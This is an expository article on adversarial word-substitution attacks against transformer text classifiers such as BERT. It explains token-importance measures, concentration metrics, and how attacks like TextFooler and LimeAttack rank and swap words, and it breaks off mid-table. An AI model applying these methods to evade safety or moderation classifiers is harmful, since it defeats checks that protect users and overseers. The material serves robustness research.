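# Attacks that rely on a few critical tokens, and models that spread importance across many

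## Tokens, transformers and attacks that change a few words

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one category from a fixed list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives spam filtering, choosing a tool for an AI agent and screening generated responses for safety as typical uses. An adversarial attack on a classifier makes a small change to an input so that the program's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. In text, the change usually affects a few words, and many attacks choose them by estimating how much each word matters to the decision. How well this works depends on how the classifier combines words into a decision. Most current classifiers do this with a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in the large language models behind chatbots.

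### Tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. Words are often split into pieces by byte pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. The procedure starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a collection of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model of the same name that is often the target of attacks on text and has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Most attacks on text are measured by the number of words changed, but replacing one word can change two or three tokens if the vocabulary contains the new word only in pieces.

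For images, the tokens are small square patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a plain transformer to sequences of these patches and got excellent results on standard recognition tests. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide, cut into squares p pixels on a side, yields hw/p² patches (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The later steps are much the same for text and images, so researchers can test ideas about important tokens on both.

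The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller of the two BERT models), and adds information about the token's position in the sequence.

### Attention heads and layers

At this stage, the vector for a word contains no information about the words around it. Attention heads move information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and defined the calculation that a head performs.

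The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key. (Without the division, long keys would produce very large numbers.) The result is a raw score s_ij. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into weights:

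a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The attention weight a_ij is the share of one head's total weight that position i gives to token j. For each position i, the weights are all positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, and passes on r_i.

In the five-word review "Perfect performance by the actor", one head updating one position might give raw scores of 3 to "Perfect", 1 to "performance", 0 to "by", 0 to "the" and 1 to "actor". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7, 1, 1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 73.0, 9.9, 3.6, 3.6 and 9.9 per cent. "Perfect" scores two points more than "performance" but gets about seven times the weight, because each extra point multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. If all five raw scores were equal, each word would get 20 per cent. The weights always add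 up to 100 per cent, so a head can give more weight to one token only by giving less to the rest.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, then passes each position's vector separately through a small network. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and six layers to process an input sentence. The smaller BERT has twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 heads in all. Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and show that the heads in a layer act independently, each adding its own output to the total. Apart from a rescaling step, the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added at that position.

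This design lets a word affect the output by many routes. One head may put 73 per cent of its weight on "Perfect" while the head beside it puts most of its weight on "actor", and the model adds the two results. From the second layer on, the vectors that a head averages already mix information from several words, so the vector at "actor" may carry a good deal of information about "Perfect". A large attention weight in one head is therefore weak evidence that the final decision depends on that word. Researchers have several other measures of a token's importance.

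### From a vector to a decision

BERT places a special classification token in front of every input. The last step of the classifier takes in only this token's final vector, so, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out, that vector has to contain all the necessary information from the whole text. Devlin and colleagues multiply the vector by a matrix with one row per category to get a raw score for each category, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The classifier outputs the category with the highest probability. Image transformers with a classification token work in the same way.

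In a large language model of the GPT type, by contrast, a token can draw only on the tokens to its left, and the output is a probability for every possible next token instead of for each category. If someone asks the model a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" can serve as the classifier's score. Results on classifiers are therefore relevant to language models, but they may not carry over.

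The margin is the distance between the model's score and the point at which its decision changes. With two categories that point is 50 per cent, so a review that the model scores as 74 per cent negative has a margin of 24 percentage points. Percentages understate differences between large margins, since moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes a bigger change in the raw scores than moving from 50 to 74. The gap between the two raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is often a clearer measure. The decision changes when this gap reaches zero. A 74 per cent score corresponds to a gap of about 1.0, and a 99 per cent score to about 4.6.

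An attacker has to close that gap. The number of words they must change depends on how large the gap is and how much any one word contributes to it.

### Adversarial examples

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that makes a model fail in a way the attacker specified beforehand, when the model handled the original input correctly. The failure can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). These are equivalent when there are only two categories. The definition also applies to models other than classifiers. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker changes "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence, and a translation model puts "22°C" in the German. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),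 a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

The five-word film review above is a real example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for building such attacks. A BERT-based classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99 per cent confidence. When the attack program TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the review as negative with 100 per cent confidence, though a person would read both versions as the same praise. The swap moved the gap in raw scores by more than nine points, even allowing for rounding, which is about twice what the attacker needed to change the label.

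Other flips are much narrower. In an example from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), a classifier correctly rated a review of a *Hellraiser* film as negative with 74.30 per cent confidence. The attack changed nine words, including "sort" to "kind" and "watched" to "witnessed", and the rating became positive with 51.03 per cent confidence, just past the decision threshold. Together, the nine changes moved the raw-score gap by about 1.1 points. The two cases show that an attack can succeed through one word that determines the whole decision, or through many small gains when the classifier's margin is thin. They do not show that one model is more robust than the other, because the classifiers are different and the texts differ greatly in length.

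### What the attacker can see and change

A success rate means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that without one, nobody can test whether a proposed defence works, because no result could show that it fails.

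What an attacker knows depends mostly on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its learned numbers, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error would grow as each number in the input changes. According to Roth and colleagues, a single backward pass through the model gives an approximate ranking of every possible change, though the approximation assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the original text. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds gray-box access, which lies in between, and no-box access, in which the attacker cannot reach the model directly. It also explains that tests of defences tend to assume white-box access because the strongest attacks give the most accurate picture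 of a defence's robustness, and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

A black-box attacker learns much more from a model that returns scores than from one that returns only labels. With scores, the attacker can change one word, see the confidence drop from 99 to 91 per cent, and know that the word matters. With labels alone, the model returns "positive" before and after the change, so the attacker learns only that the decision has not flipped. Attacks still succeed with labels alone. *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes such an attack, includes a long negative film review that BERT classified as positive after changes that included replacing "sad" with "bleak" and "poor" with "flawed".

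The budget limits how much the attacker may do. For images, it is usually an upper bound on the distance between the original and the altered input, as in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). For text, it is more often a maximum number or share of changed words. A second kind of budget limits queries, since a service may charge for each one or block a user who sends thousands. An attacker who tests a 200-word review by removing one word at a time needs 200 queries before making any useful change.

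The last limit is that the text must keep its meaning. Replacing "Perfect" with "Dreadful" makes a review negative, so a classifier that then labels it negative has not been fooled. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, include this requirement in their definition: the model's answer must change while the similarity between the old text and the new stays above a set threshold. In practice a program measures the similarity, and such programs tend to accept replacements they should reject. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large fraction of the replacements made by four widely used substitution methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

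Reported success rates are much lower when attacks must meet strict limits on what they change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four things that an attacker may have to preserve: meaning, grammar, closeness in spelling, and the appearance of an unaltered text. The researchers asked people to rate whether the changes made by two leading attacks kept the original meaning, from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. In one review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers then added a grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds until the average rating reached "agree". Against BERT on short film reviews, the stricter attack succeeded 10.6 per cent of the time, down from 86.6 per cent.

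So a high success rate may reflect a loose rule about preserving meaning as much as a weak model, and a comparison between two models is fair only if the attacker faces the same rule in both. Some attacks still succeeded under the stricter rule, including one that changed a verdict from negative to positive by replacing "film" with "films". But the stricter rule allows fewer replacements for each word, so an attacker who has found the one word a decision depends on may have only two or three acceptable synonyms to try.

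### The choice of words

TextAttack splits every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of altering the text, and a search method that decides which alterations to try. It sorts 16 published attacks this way, and eight of them use the same basic search, which ranks the words by estimated importance and works down the list. This makes sense when the attacker can change only a few words. In "Perfect performance by the actor", only "Perfect" expresses praise, so an attacker limited to one swap would probably waste it on any other word.

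In a longer review, importance can be spread across many words. The writer may praise the script, the lighting, the score and the lead actor in forty words, each of which pushes the classifier a little towards "positive". Replacing the highest-ranked word may then hardly change the margin, so an attack that relies on finding a few important words may fail.

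## What makes a token important, and how concentration is measured

Whether a decision rests on forty words depends on how one measures importance. Measures can rank the same words differently because each tracks a different kind of change. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the answer it gives on text x. That score can be a probability or the gap between raw scores, and the choice affects how important each word appears.

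### Deleting a token

The most direct test is to remove a token and run the model again. The deletion score is the fall in the model's score:

d_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

If the raw-score gap for a review drops from 4.6 to 1.6 without the word "Perfect", that word has a deletion score of 3. Scores can be negative. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film reviews one at a time and found that their classifier did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead". An attacker would leave such a word alone, since it already pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

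Deletion scores from two models are hard to compare directly. Li and colleagues divided each change in the log-probability of the correct label by the original log-probability, and "masterpiece" scored 104 in one of their pre-transformer networks and 3.3 in another. The division may explain part of that difference. A drop from 99 to 50 per cent confidence scores about 68, but a drop from 60 to 50 per cent scores only 0.4. Measures of concentration avoid this problem by using each token's share of the total.

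Deleting a word can also distort the measure of its importance. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall just because the text is odd. Replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol only partly solves this, because the symbol is unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. If BERT's own guesses fill the gap instead, they match the missing word about half the time, so a predictable word gets a low importance score even if the decision depends on it.

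For large language models, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by its probability:

A_i = log [ P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

This requires the model's probabilities, which many services do not return. An attacker or auditor who sees only text also has to account for chance, because a chatbot can give different responses to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore swap a token for its nearest neighbours in meaning and compare whole samples of responses.

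Some tokens also get high scores just because the text stops making sense without them. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the response whatever evidence the rest of the prompt contains, so a deletion test may attribute nearly all the importance to the question.

The basic method runs the model once per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a way to estimate all the deletion scores together by giving each token a weight that can vary continuously from present to deleted.

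### Gradients and attention

Someone with white-box access can avoid the repeated runs, because one backward pass gives the gradient of the score, ∂f/∂x_i, for every token. Each gradient has one number per coordinate of the token's vector, and researchers have to reduce these to a single score, for instance by taking the gradient's length. Gradient times input does this by multiplying each coordinate of the token's vector by its gradient and adding up the products:

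g_i = Σ_d x_id · ∂f/∂x_id

The result estimates how far the score would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the score changes at a constant rate as the vector shrinks. The estimate is exact for a linear model. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, give another reason to multiply by the input. A malware detector's input is a long list of components, each marked 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The plain gradient can assign importance to components the app lacks, and multiplying by the input sets that importance to zero.

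Integrated gradients do without the straight-line assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image or a text whose vectors are all zero. They move in small steps from the baseline to the real input, average the gradients along the way, and multiply by the distance travelled:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

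In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. A token's score is the sum of the results for all the coordinates of its vector. The scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline. Deletion scores and plain gradients need not add up to any particular value.

One of the paper's examples shows why the path matters. A function equals x from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant. But along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the function's full rise.

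Computing the attention weight a_ij doesn't require changing the text or looking at the model's answer, and each head has its own set of weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that averaging the weights over heads is an unreliable guide to influence. The paper's method uses deletion tests to learn how much each head should count, and it does about as well as methods that need many deletions for every text.

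Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared the measures on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They masked parts of the tokens' vectors in proportion to the importance scores, recorded the effect on the answer, and reported the logarithm of each method's result relative to random scores, so zero means no better than chance. On factual sentences such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", attention in the last layer averaged −0.04, blanking out tokens one at a time 0.46, integrated gradients 0.48 and gradient times input 0.59. On biographies, blanking out tokens moved ahead of both gradient methods, scoring 3.67 against 2.04 for gradient times input and 1.78 for integrated gradients, while attention scored 0.26. The test probably favours measures that rely on masking, as it does, but attention still came last or second to last among ten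 methods on all three tasks.

### Necessary and sufficient tokens

An important token may be necessary, meaning the answer changes if the token is removed, or sufficient, meaning the answer survives with only this token. A deletion score tests necessity, while testing sufficiency requires keeping the token and removing or replacing everything else.

Balkır and colleagues illustrate the difference between necessary and sufficient tokens with the sentence "I hate women", which a classifier should label as hate speech. The word "women" is necessary for that label, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless. A classifier that treats the word as sufficient will flag some of those harmless sentences.

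Their method turns both ideas into probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives text x the answer y. The necessity of token i is the probability that the answer changes when the token changes, taken over texts close to x that contain the token and also get the answer y. Sufficiency runs the other way:

S_i = P(the answer becomes y when token i goes in)

Here the texts are close to x but lack the token and get a different answer. To estimate these values, the researchers mask random groups of words, fill the gaps with phrases from a language model trained on neutral sentences, and classify the results. They always mask the word in question when estimating necessity and never mask it when estimating sufficiency.

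A set of tokens is also necessary if removing all of it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer with only that set. For an attacker, the most useful measure is often the size of the smallest necessary set. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest group of words whose removal flips a decision, and trained a second model to search for it because there are too many groups to try them all. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words and more than 1.3 million triples.

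Importance scores for single tokens may reveal little about groups of tokens. If two separate groups are each sufficient for the model's prediction, neither is necessary, since removing one leaves the other, so an attacker has to damage both.

### Measuring concentration

Once every token has a score, we can describe how unequal the scores are. For example, suppose two ten-word texts each have importance scores that add up to 10. In profile A, the scores are 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros, while in profile B, all ten scores are 1.

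Suppose for now that the scores add up, and that the label flips when the total falls below 5. Removing one word is then enough to flip the label for A, while B requires removing six. The number also depends on the margin, because if the label flips below 9.5, removing one word is enough for either text, however evenly its scores are spread.

All the usual measures start from the shares p_i = |r_i| / Σ|r_j|, where r_i is the score of token i. The simplest is the combined share of the top k tokens. The top three words carry 90 per cent of the total in profile A and 30 per cent in profile B. Entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, takes every token into account, but most people find its units hard to interpret. Its exponential, exp(H), is called the effective number of tokens, because it is the number of equally important tokens that would have the same entropy. Profile A has an entropy of 1.16, so its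 effective number is 3.2.

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one token has everything. With m shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula is

G = 1 − 2 Σ_k p_(k) (m − k + ½)/m

which gives 0.75 for A. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, several of which come from the study of wealth. One requires that taking from a large share and giving to a small one should lower the measure. Only the Gini coefficient satisfied all six.

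Melis and colleagues use two formulas that run in the opposite direction, so that a higher number means a more even profile. They devised neither formula themselves, but they brought them together to test whether evenness goes with robustness in malware detectors. The first uses F(k), the share of the top k tokens:

E1 = 2/(m − 1) × [m − Σ_k F(k)]

For A, the values of F(k) are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and then six ones, which add up to 9.25. E1 is therefore 2/9 × (10 − 9.25), or about 0.17. The second formula divides the total by the largest score and by the number of tokens:

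E2 = Σ|r_i| / (m × max|r_i|)

For A this is 10/(10 × 6), again about 0.17.

| Measure | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top token | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the top three | 90% | 30% |
| Entropy | 1.16 | 2.30 |
| Effective number of tokens | 3.2 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.75 | 0 |
| E1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| E2 | 0.17 | 1 |

E1 and E2 agree on A by coincidence. E1 is the Gini coefficient reversed and rescaled (E1 = 1 − mG/(m − 1)), so reporting both E1 and the Gini coefficient adds no information. E2 depends only on the share of the largest token. In a text with one score of 5.5 and nine of 0.5, E2 is 0.18, about the same as in A, but E1 is 0.50. An attacker who can change one word would find the two texts about equally easy to attack. With three changes, the attacker could remove 90 per cent of the total in A but only 65 per cent in the other text.

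Text length affects these measures differently. If the ten words of B are placed in a text with ninety neutral words, E1 falls from 1 to 0.09 but the effective number stays at 10, because the same ten words still contribute equally to the decision. If text A is repeated so that every score occurs twice, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.75 but the effective number doubles to 6.4. Evenness is therefore the better guide when an attacker can change a fixed share of the text, and the effective number is better when the attacker can change a fixed number of words.

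The difference is especially clear when there are many tokens. *TAME* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.71 for a Llama model, close to that of profile A, but across 409,330 tokens. The top 10 per cent accounted for 50.5 per cent of the total score, which is unequal but still spreads half the total over about 41,000 tokens. The scores measured how much each token in the training data contributed to teaching the model bad behaviour, so the result is not about attacks on a prompt.

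How scores are turned into shares also matters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates entropy after passing the scores through a softmax instead of dividing them by their sum. For profile A, this gives an effective number of about 1.3 instead of 3.2, because the softmax exaggerates large differences. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also change the softmax result. Taking absolute values treats a word that opposes the answer like one that supports it. With attention weights, a single token can dominate the result. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), leaving out the first token raises the average entropy for LLaMA-8B from 1.21 to 2.61.

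### When words do not simply add up

The calculation for profiles A and B assumed that each word makes a fixed contribution. Transformers can combine words in other ways, in which case the scores for single words may be misleading.

In "A brilliant, superb film", either adjective may be enough for a positive label. Deleting one leaves the other, so both deletion scores are near zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show the same effect in a tiny network whose output stops changing once its two inputs add up to 1. With both inputs at 1, setting either to zero has no effect. The gradients are also zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients give each input half the credit, because the path from the baseline passes through the region where both inputs still affect the output.

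Redundancy of this kind is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the questions in a test on long documents depended on a fact that also appeared outside the marked location. When they covered the marked location with a grey box, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 86 per cent of its correct answers if the fact had a copy elsewhere, but only 16 per cent if it appeared just once. When they covered every copy of a repeated fact, the model kept 31 per cent. All four models they tested showed the effect, but the samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model for facts with copies, and the researchers covered regions of a page instead of single words.

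Methods that remove many parts of a text at once can detect copies, but they divide the credit among them. Yuan and colleagues also applied a method of this kind, which fits a simple model to random deletions. When copies were present, the marked passage got about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together got about as much as a single passage normally would. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* instead uses a method called RISE, which gives credit only for information that the rest of the context does not contain, so copies get little credit by design. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce different profiles for the same text.

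A model may not use all the redundant evidence in a text. Li and colleagues trained small networks on word vectors with 50 coordinates and found that one coordinate dominated nearly every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, another became dominant, and performance did not drop even after they removed both. The first networks had therefore depended heavily on one coordinate even though the others held enough information. Similarly, a classifier might respond only to "brilliant" and ignore "superb", so changing one word would defeat it.

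In the opposite case, a decision needs two words together, as when "not bad" makes a review positive. Removing either word changes the answer, so each looks decisive. The deletion scores correctly show that both words are necessary, but they add up to twice the total effect.

Other measures disagree about how to divide the credit. One is the Shapley value, which is the average rise in the score when a token is added, over all possible orders of adding the tokens to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so both deletion scores are 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally, so the effective number of inputs is 1 or 2 depending on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference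 between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

### Scores near their ceiling

A score is saturated when it is so close to its maximum that most changes hardly move it. Suppose the numbers in profile A are contributions to the raw-score gap, so that the gap is 10 and the model is 99.995 per cent confident. Removing the most important word lowers the gap to 4, but confidence falls only to 98.2 per cent. Removing any other word lowers confidence by at most 0.03 percentage points. The top word therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the total measured in raw scores, but 98 per cent measured in probabilities. For profile B, each deletion lowers confidence by less than 0.01 points, so an attacker would see ten deletion scores of zero if the service rounds to whole percentages.

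Gradients of the probability have the same problem. For two categories, the slope of the probability with respect to the raw-score gap is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at 50 per cent confidence to about 0.01 at 99 per cent. This shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so in theory each token's share of the total does not change. In practice, rounding errors can distort such small gradients, and other parts of the network may saturate for some tokens but not others.

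A simple remedy is to use the raw-score gap, which keeps changing after the probability levels off. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a considerable improvement from a similar switch, though on a different task, tracing a model's answers to training documents.

Saturation can make a profile look highly concentrated rather than flat, because little signal is left to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured the importance of attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the final answer tokens are almost certain and leave little signal. In the distilled models (those trained to imitate another model), one head out of hundreds held at least 96 per cent of the remaining signal. The resulting ranking of heads was almost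 unrelated to the ranking without the written reasoning, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.12.

### What a flat profile can mean

A flat profile can arise because many words each add a little to the score, because the words are redundant, because the decision needs all of them at once, or because the measure is poor. These causes have very different consequences for an attacker. In the table below, ten words give a total score of 10, and the label flips when the score falls below 5.

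| How the words combine | Deletion score of each | Shapley value of each | Words to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Any one word gives the full 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| The full 10 needs all ten words | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, each of the ten words has a Shapley value of 1, as in profile B, because the words are interchangeable and the values must add up to the total. E1 and E2 are also 1 in every row. Yet the attacker has to remove six words in the first row, all ten in the second and only one in the third.

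The deletion scores sum to 10, 0 and 100 in the three cases, which helps to tell them apart. When evidence adds up, each change brings the attacker a little closer to flipping the label, and ranking the words hardly helps because they all contribute equally. When words are redundant, an attacker who tests them one at a time learns nothing, because the score does not change until all of them are gone. An attacker who recognises them as synonyms could still change them as a group, which takes only two changes if there are two copies.

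A poor measure can make importance look spread across many words when it isn't. Rounding probabilities can make ten words of unequal importance look equally unimportant, and averaged attention weights can look even while the answer depends on a single word. An attacker with a better measure would need to change only that word.

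## How attacks rank tokens, and how much the ranking helps

A ranking attack orders tokens by estimated importance and changes them in that order. The best-known one for text is TextFooler, which swapped "Perfect" for "Spotless" in the five-word film review. Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer attacks. It works without gradients on any model that returns scores.

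### TextFooler step by step

Jin and colleagues assumed that "only some keywords act as influential signals for the prediction model". An attacker who finds those keywords can flip the decision by changing little of the text. *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same assumption behind earlier word-level attacks in general.

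TextFooler first scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the correct label. If deleting the word is enough to change the model's label, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new label. With two categories, the rise equals the fall, so the score doubles. For example, if the model labels a review correctly with 99 per cent confidence, a word whose deletion lowers this to 60 per cent scores 0.39, while one whose deletion lowers it to 40 per cent scores 1.18.

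The program then sorts the words by score and drops stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would usually ruin the grammar. The stop-word list also contains "none", so the attack skips some words that could well decide a review.

TextFooler takes the highest-ranked remaining word and collects up to 50 possible synonyms from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) TextFooler keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech as the original and tries each in the sentence. It then uses a separate program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the new sentence with the old one, and discards any candidate that changes the meaning too much by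 this measure.

TextFooler queries the target model once for each surviving candidate. If any candidates flip the label, it picks the one of those that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without flipping the label.

Ranking the words in "Perfect performance by the actor" takes five queries. The attack then skips "by" and "the" as stop words, which leaves three words to try. If "Perfect" ranks first, the attack ends with that word, because replacing it with "Spotless" flips the label.

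TextFooler calculates the ranking only once, on the original text. If two synonyms support the same label and both have low deletion scores, the second does not move up the list after the attack replaces the first. TextFooler also never undoes a change that later turns out to be unnecessary.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on several kinds of text. The table includes a rough count of changed words, calculated from the average text length and the average share of words changed.

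| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% (about 3) | 166 |
| AG News items | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% (about 9) | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% (about 21) | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% (about 13) | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% (about 104) | 4,403 |

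The IMDB result fits the premise well, since changing about 13 of 215 words was enough to reduce accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 per cent. AG News fits it less well, because the attack changed more than a fifth of each text to reduce accuracy from 94.2 to 12.5 per cent. One reason may be that AG News has four categories. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *TF-Attack* that with more than two categories, different replacements may push the model towards different wrong answers, so the attack needs more replacements.

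Ranking accounts for a fairly small share of the queries. Ranking the tokens in an average IMDB review takes about 215 of the 1,134 queries, and most of the others test substitutes.

### Other ways to rank the words

Some attacks replace each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, so the sentence keeps its length. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) does this and measures the drop in the raw score instead of the probability. An attacker with white-box access can rank words by the length of their gradients.

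A high deletion score is of little use to an attacker if the word has no effective substitute. An attack called PWWS (for "probability weighted word saliency") therefore multiplies each word's importance by how much its best substitute lowers the model's confidence. This moves important but hard-to-replace words down the list. The ranking takes more work, because the attacker must test the substitutes for every word before making the first change.

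*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which uses word rankings to detect attacks, compared measures of word importance by how high they ranked the words that attackers had changed. Gradients did best across the types of attack, and a measure based on attention did notably worse on word-level attacks. These rankings came from texts that attackers had already altered, where the new words may be the main support for the wrong label, so the best measure for an unaltered text may be different.

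### When the model returns only labels

An attacker who sees only the model's labels, not its scores, has difficulty ranking words by deleting them one at a time. Take the two ten-word texts from the previous section, whose importance scores each added up to 10 and whose labels flipped when the total fell below 5. In profile A, deleting the word worth 6 flips the label, but deleting any other word leaves it unchanged, so the attacker cannot rank the other nine. In profile B, where every word is worth 1, no single deletion flips the label.

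Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LimeAttack*, get more information by masking several words at a time. For a text of n words, they make n copies, mask random words in each, and ask the model for labels. They then fit a linear model that predicts whether the label is still correct:

g = θ_0 + Σ_i θ_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. A word gets a large θ_i if the label tends to be wrong when that word is missing. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original text. This is an application of LIME, a general method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions.

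The estimates are rough, because the method uses n yes-or-no results to estimate n + 1 numbers, but ranking words by them still raised the attack's success rate. Against BERT on short film reviews, the attack succeeded 39.3 per cent of the time with this ranking and 30.1 per cent with the words in random order. On SST-2, another set of short film reviews, the rates were 36.5 and 32.1 per cent. An attack counted as a success only if it changed less than 10 per cent of the words, or one word in a 20-word review. Zhu and colleagues found no significant advantage for LIME over plain deletion when scores were available.

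### Replacing the ranking with a random order

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested how much word ranking contributes to an attack by removing it, a type of experiment called an ablation. They ran the same attack with the words in order of importance and in random order, and in both cases the attack chose the best available substitute for each word.

They took substitutes from three sources: GloVe word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together; WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms; and HowNet, which describes words in terms of basic units of meaning. Substitutes from all three had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and an automatic measure of similarity between the old and new texts had to stay above a strict threshold of 0.9.

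The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. The numbers in brackets are the average queries per successful attack. The last two rows are searches that do not use a ranking.

| How the attack chooses words | GloVe | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
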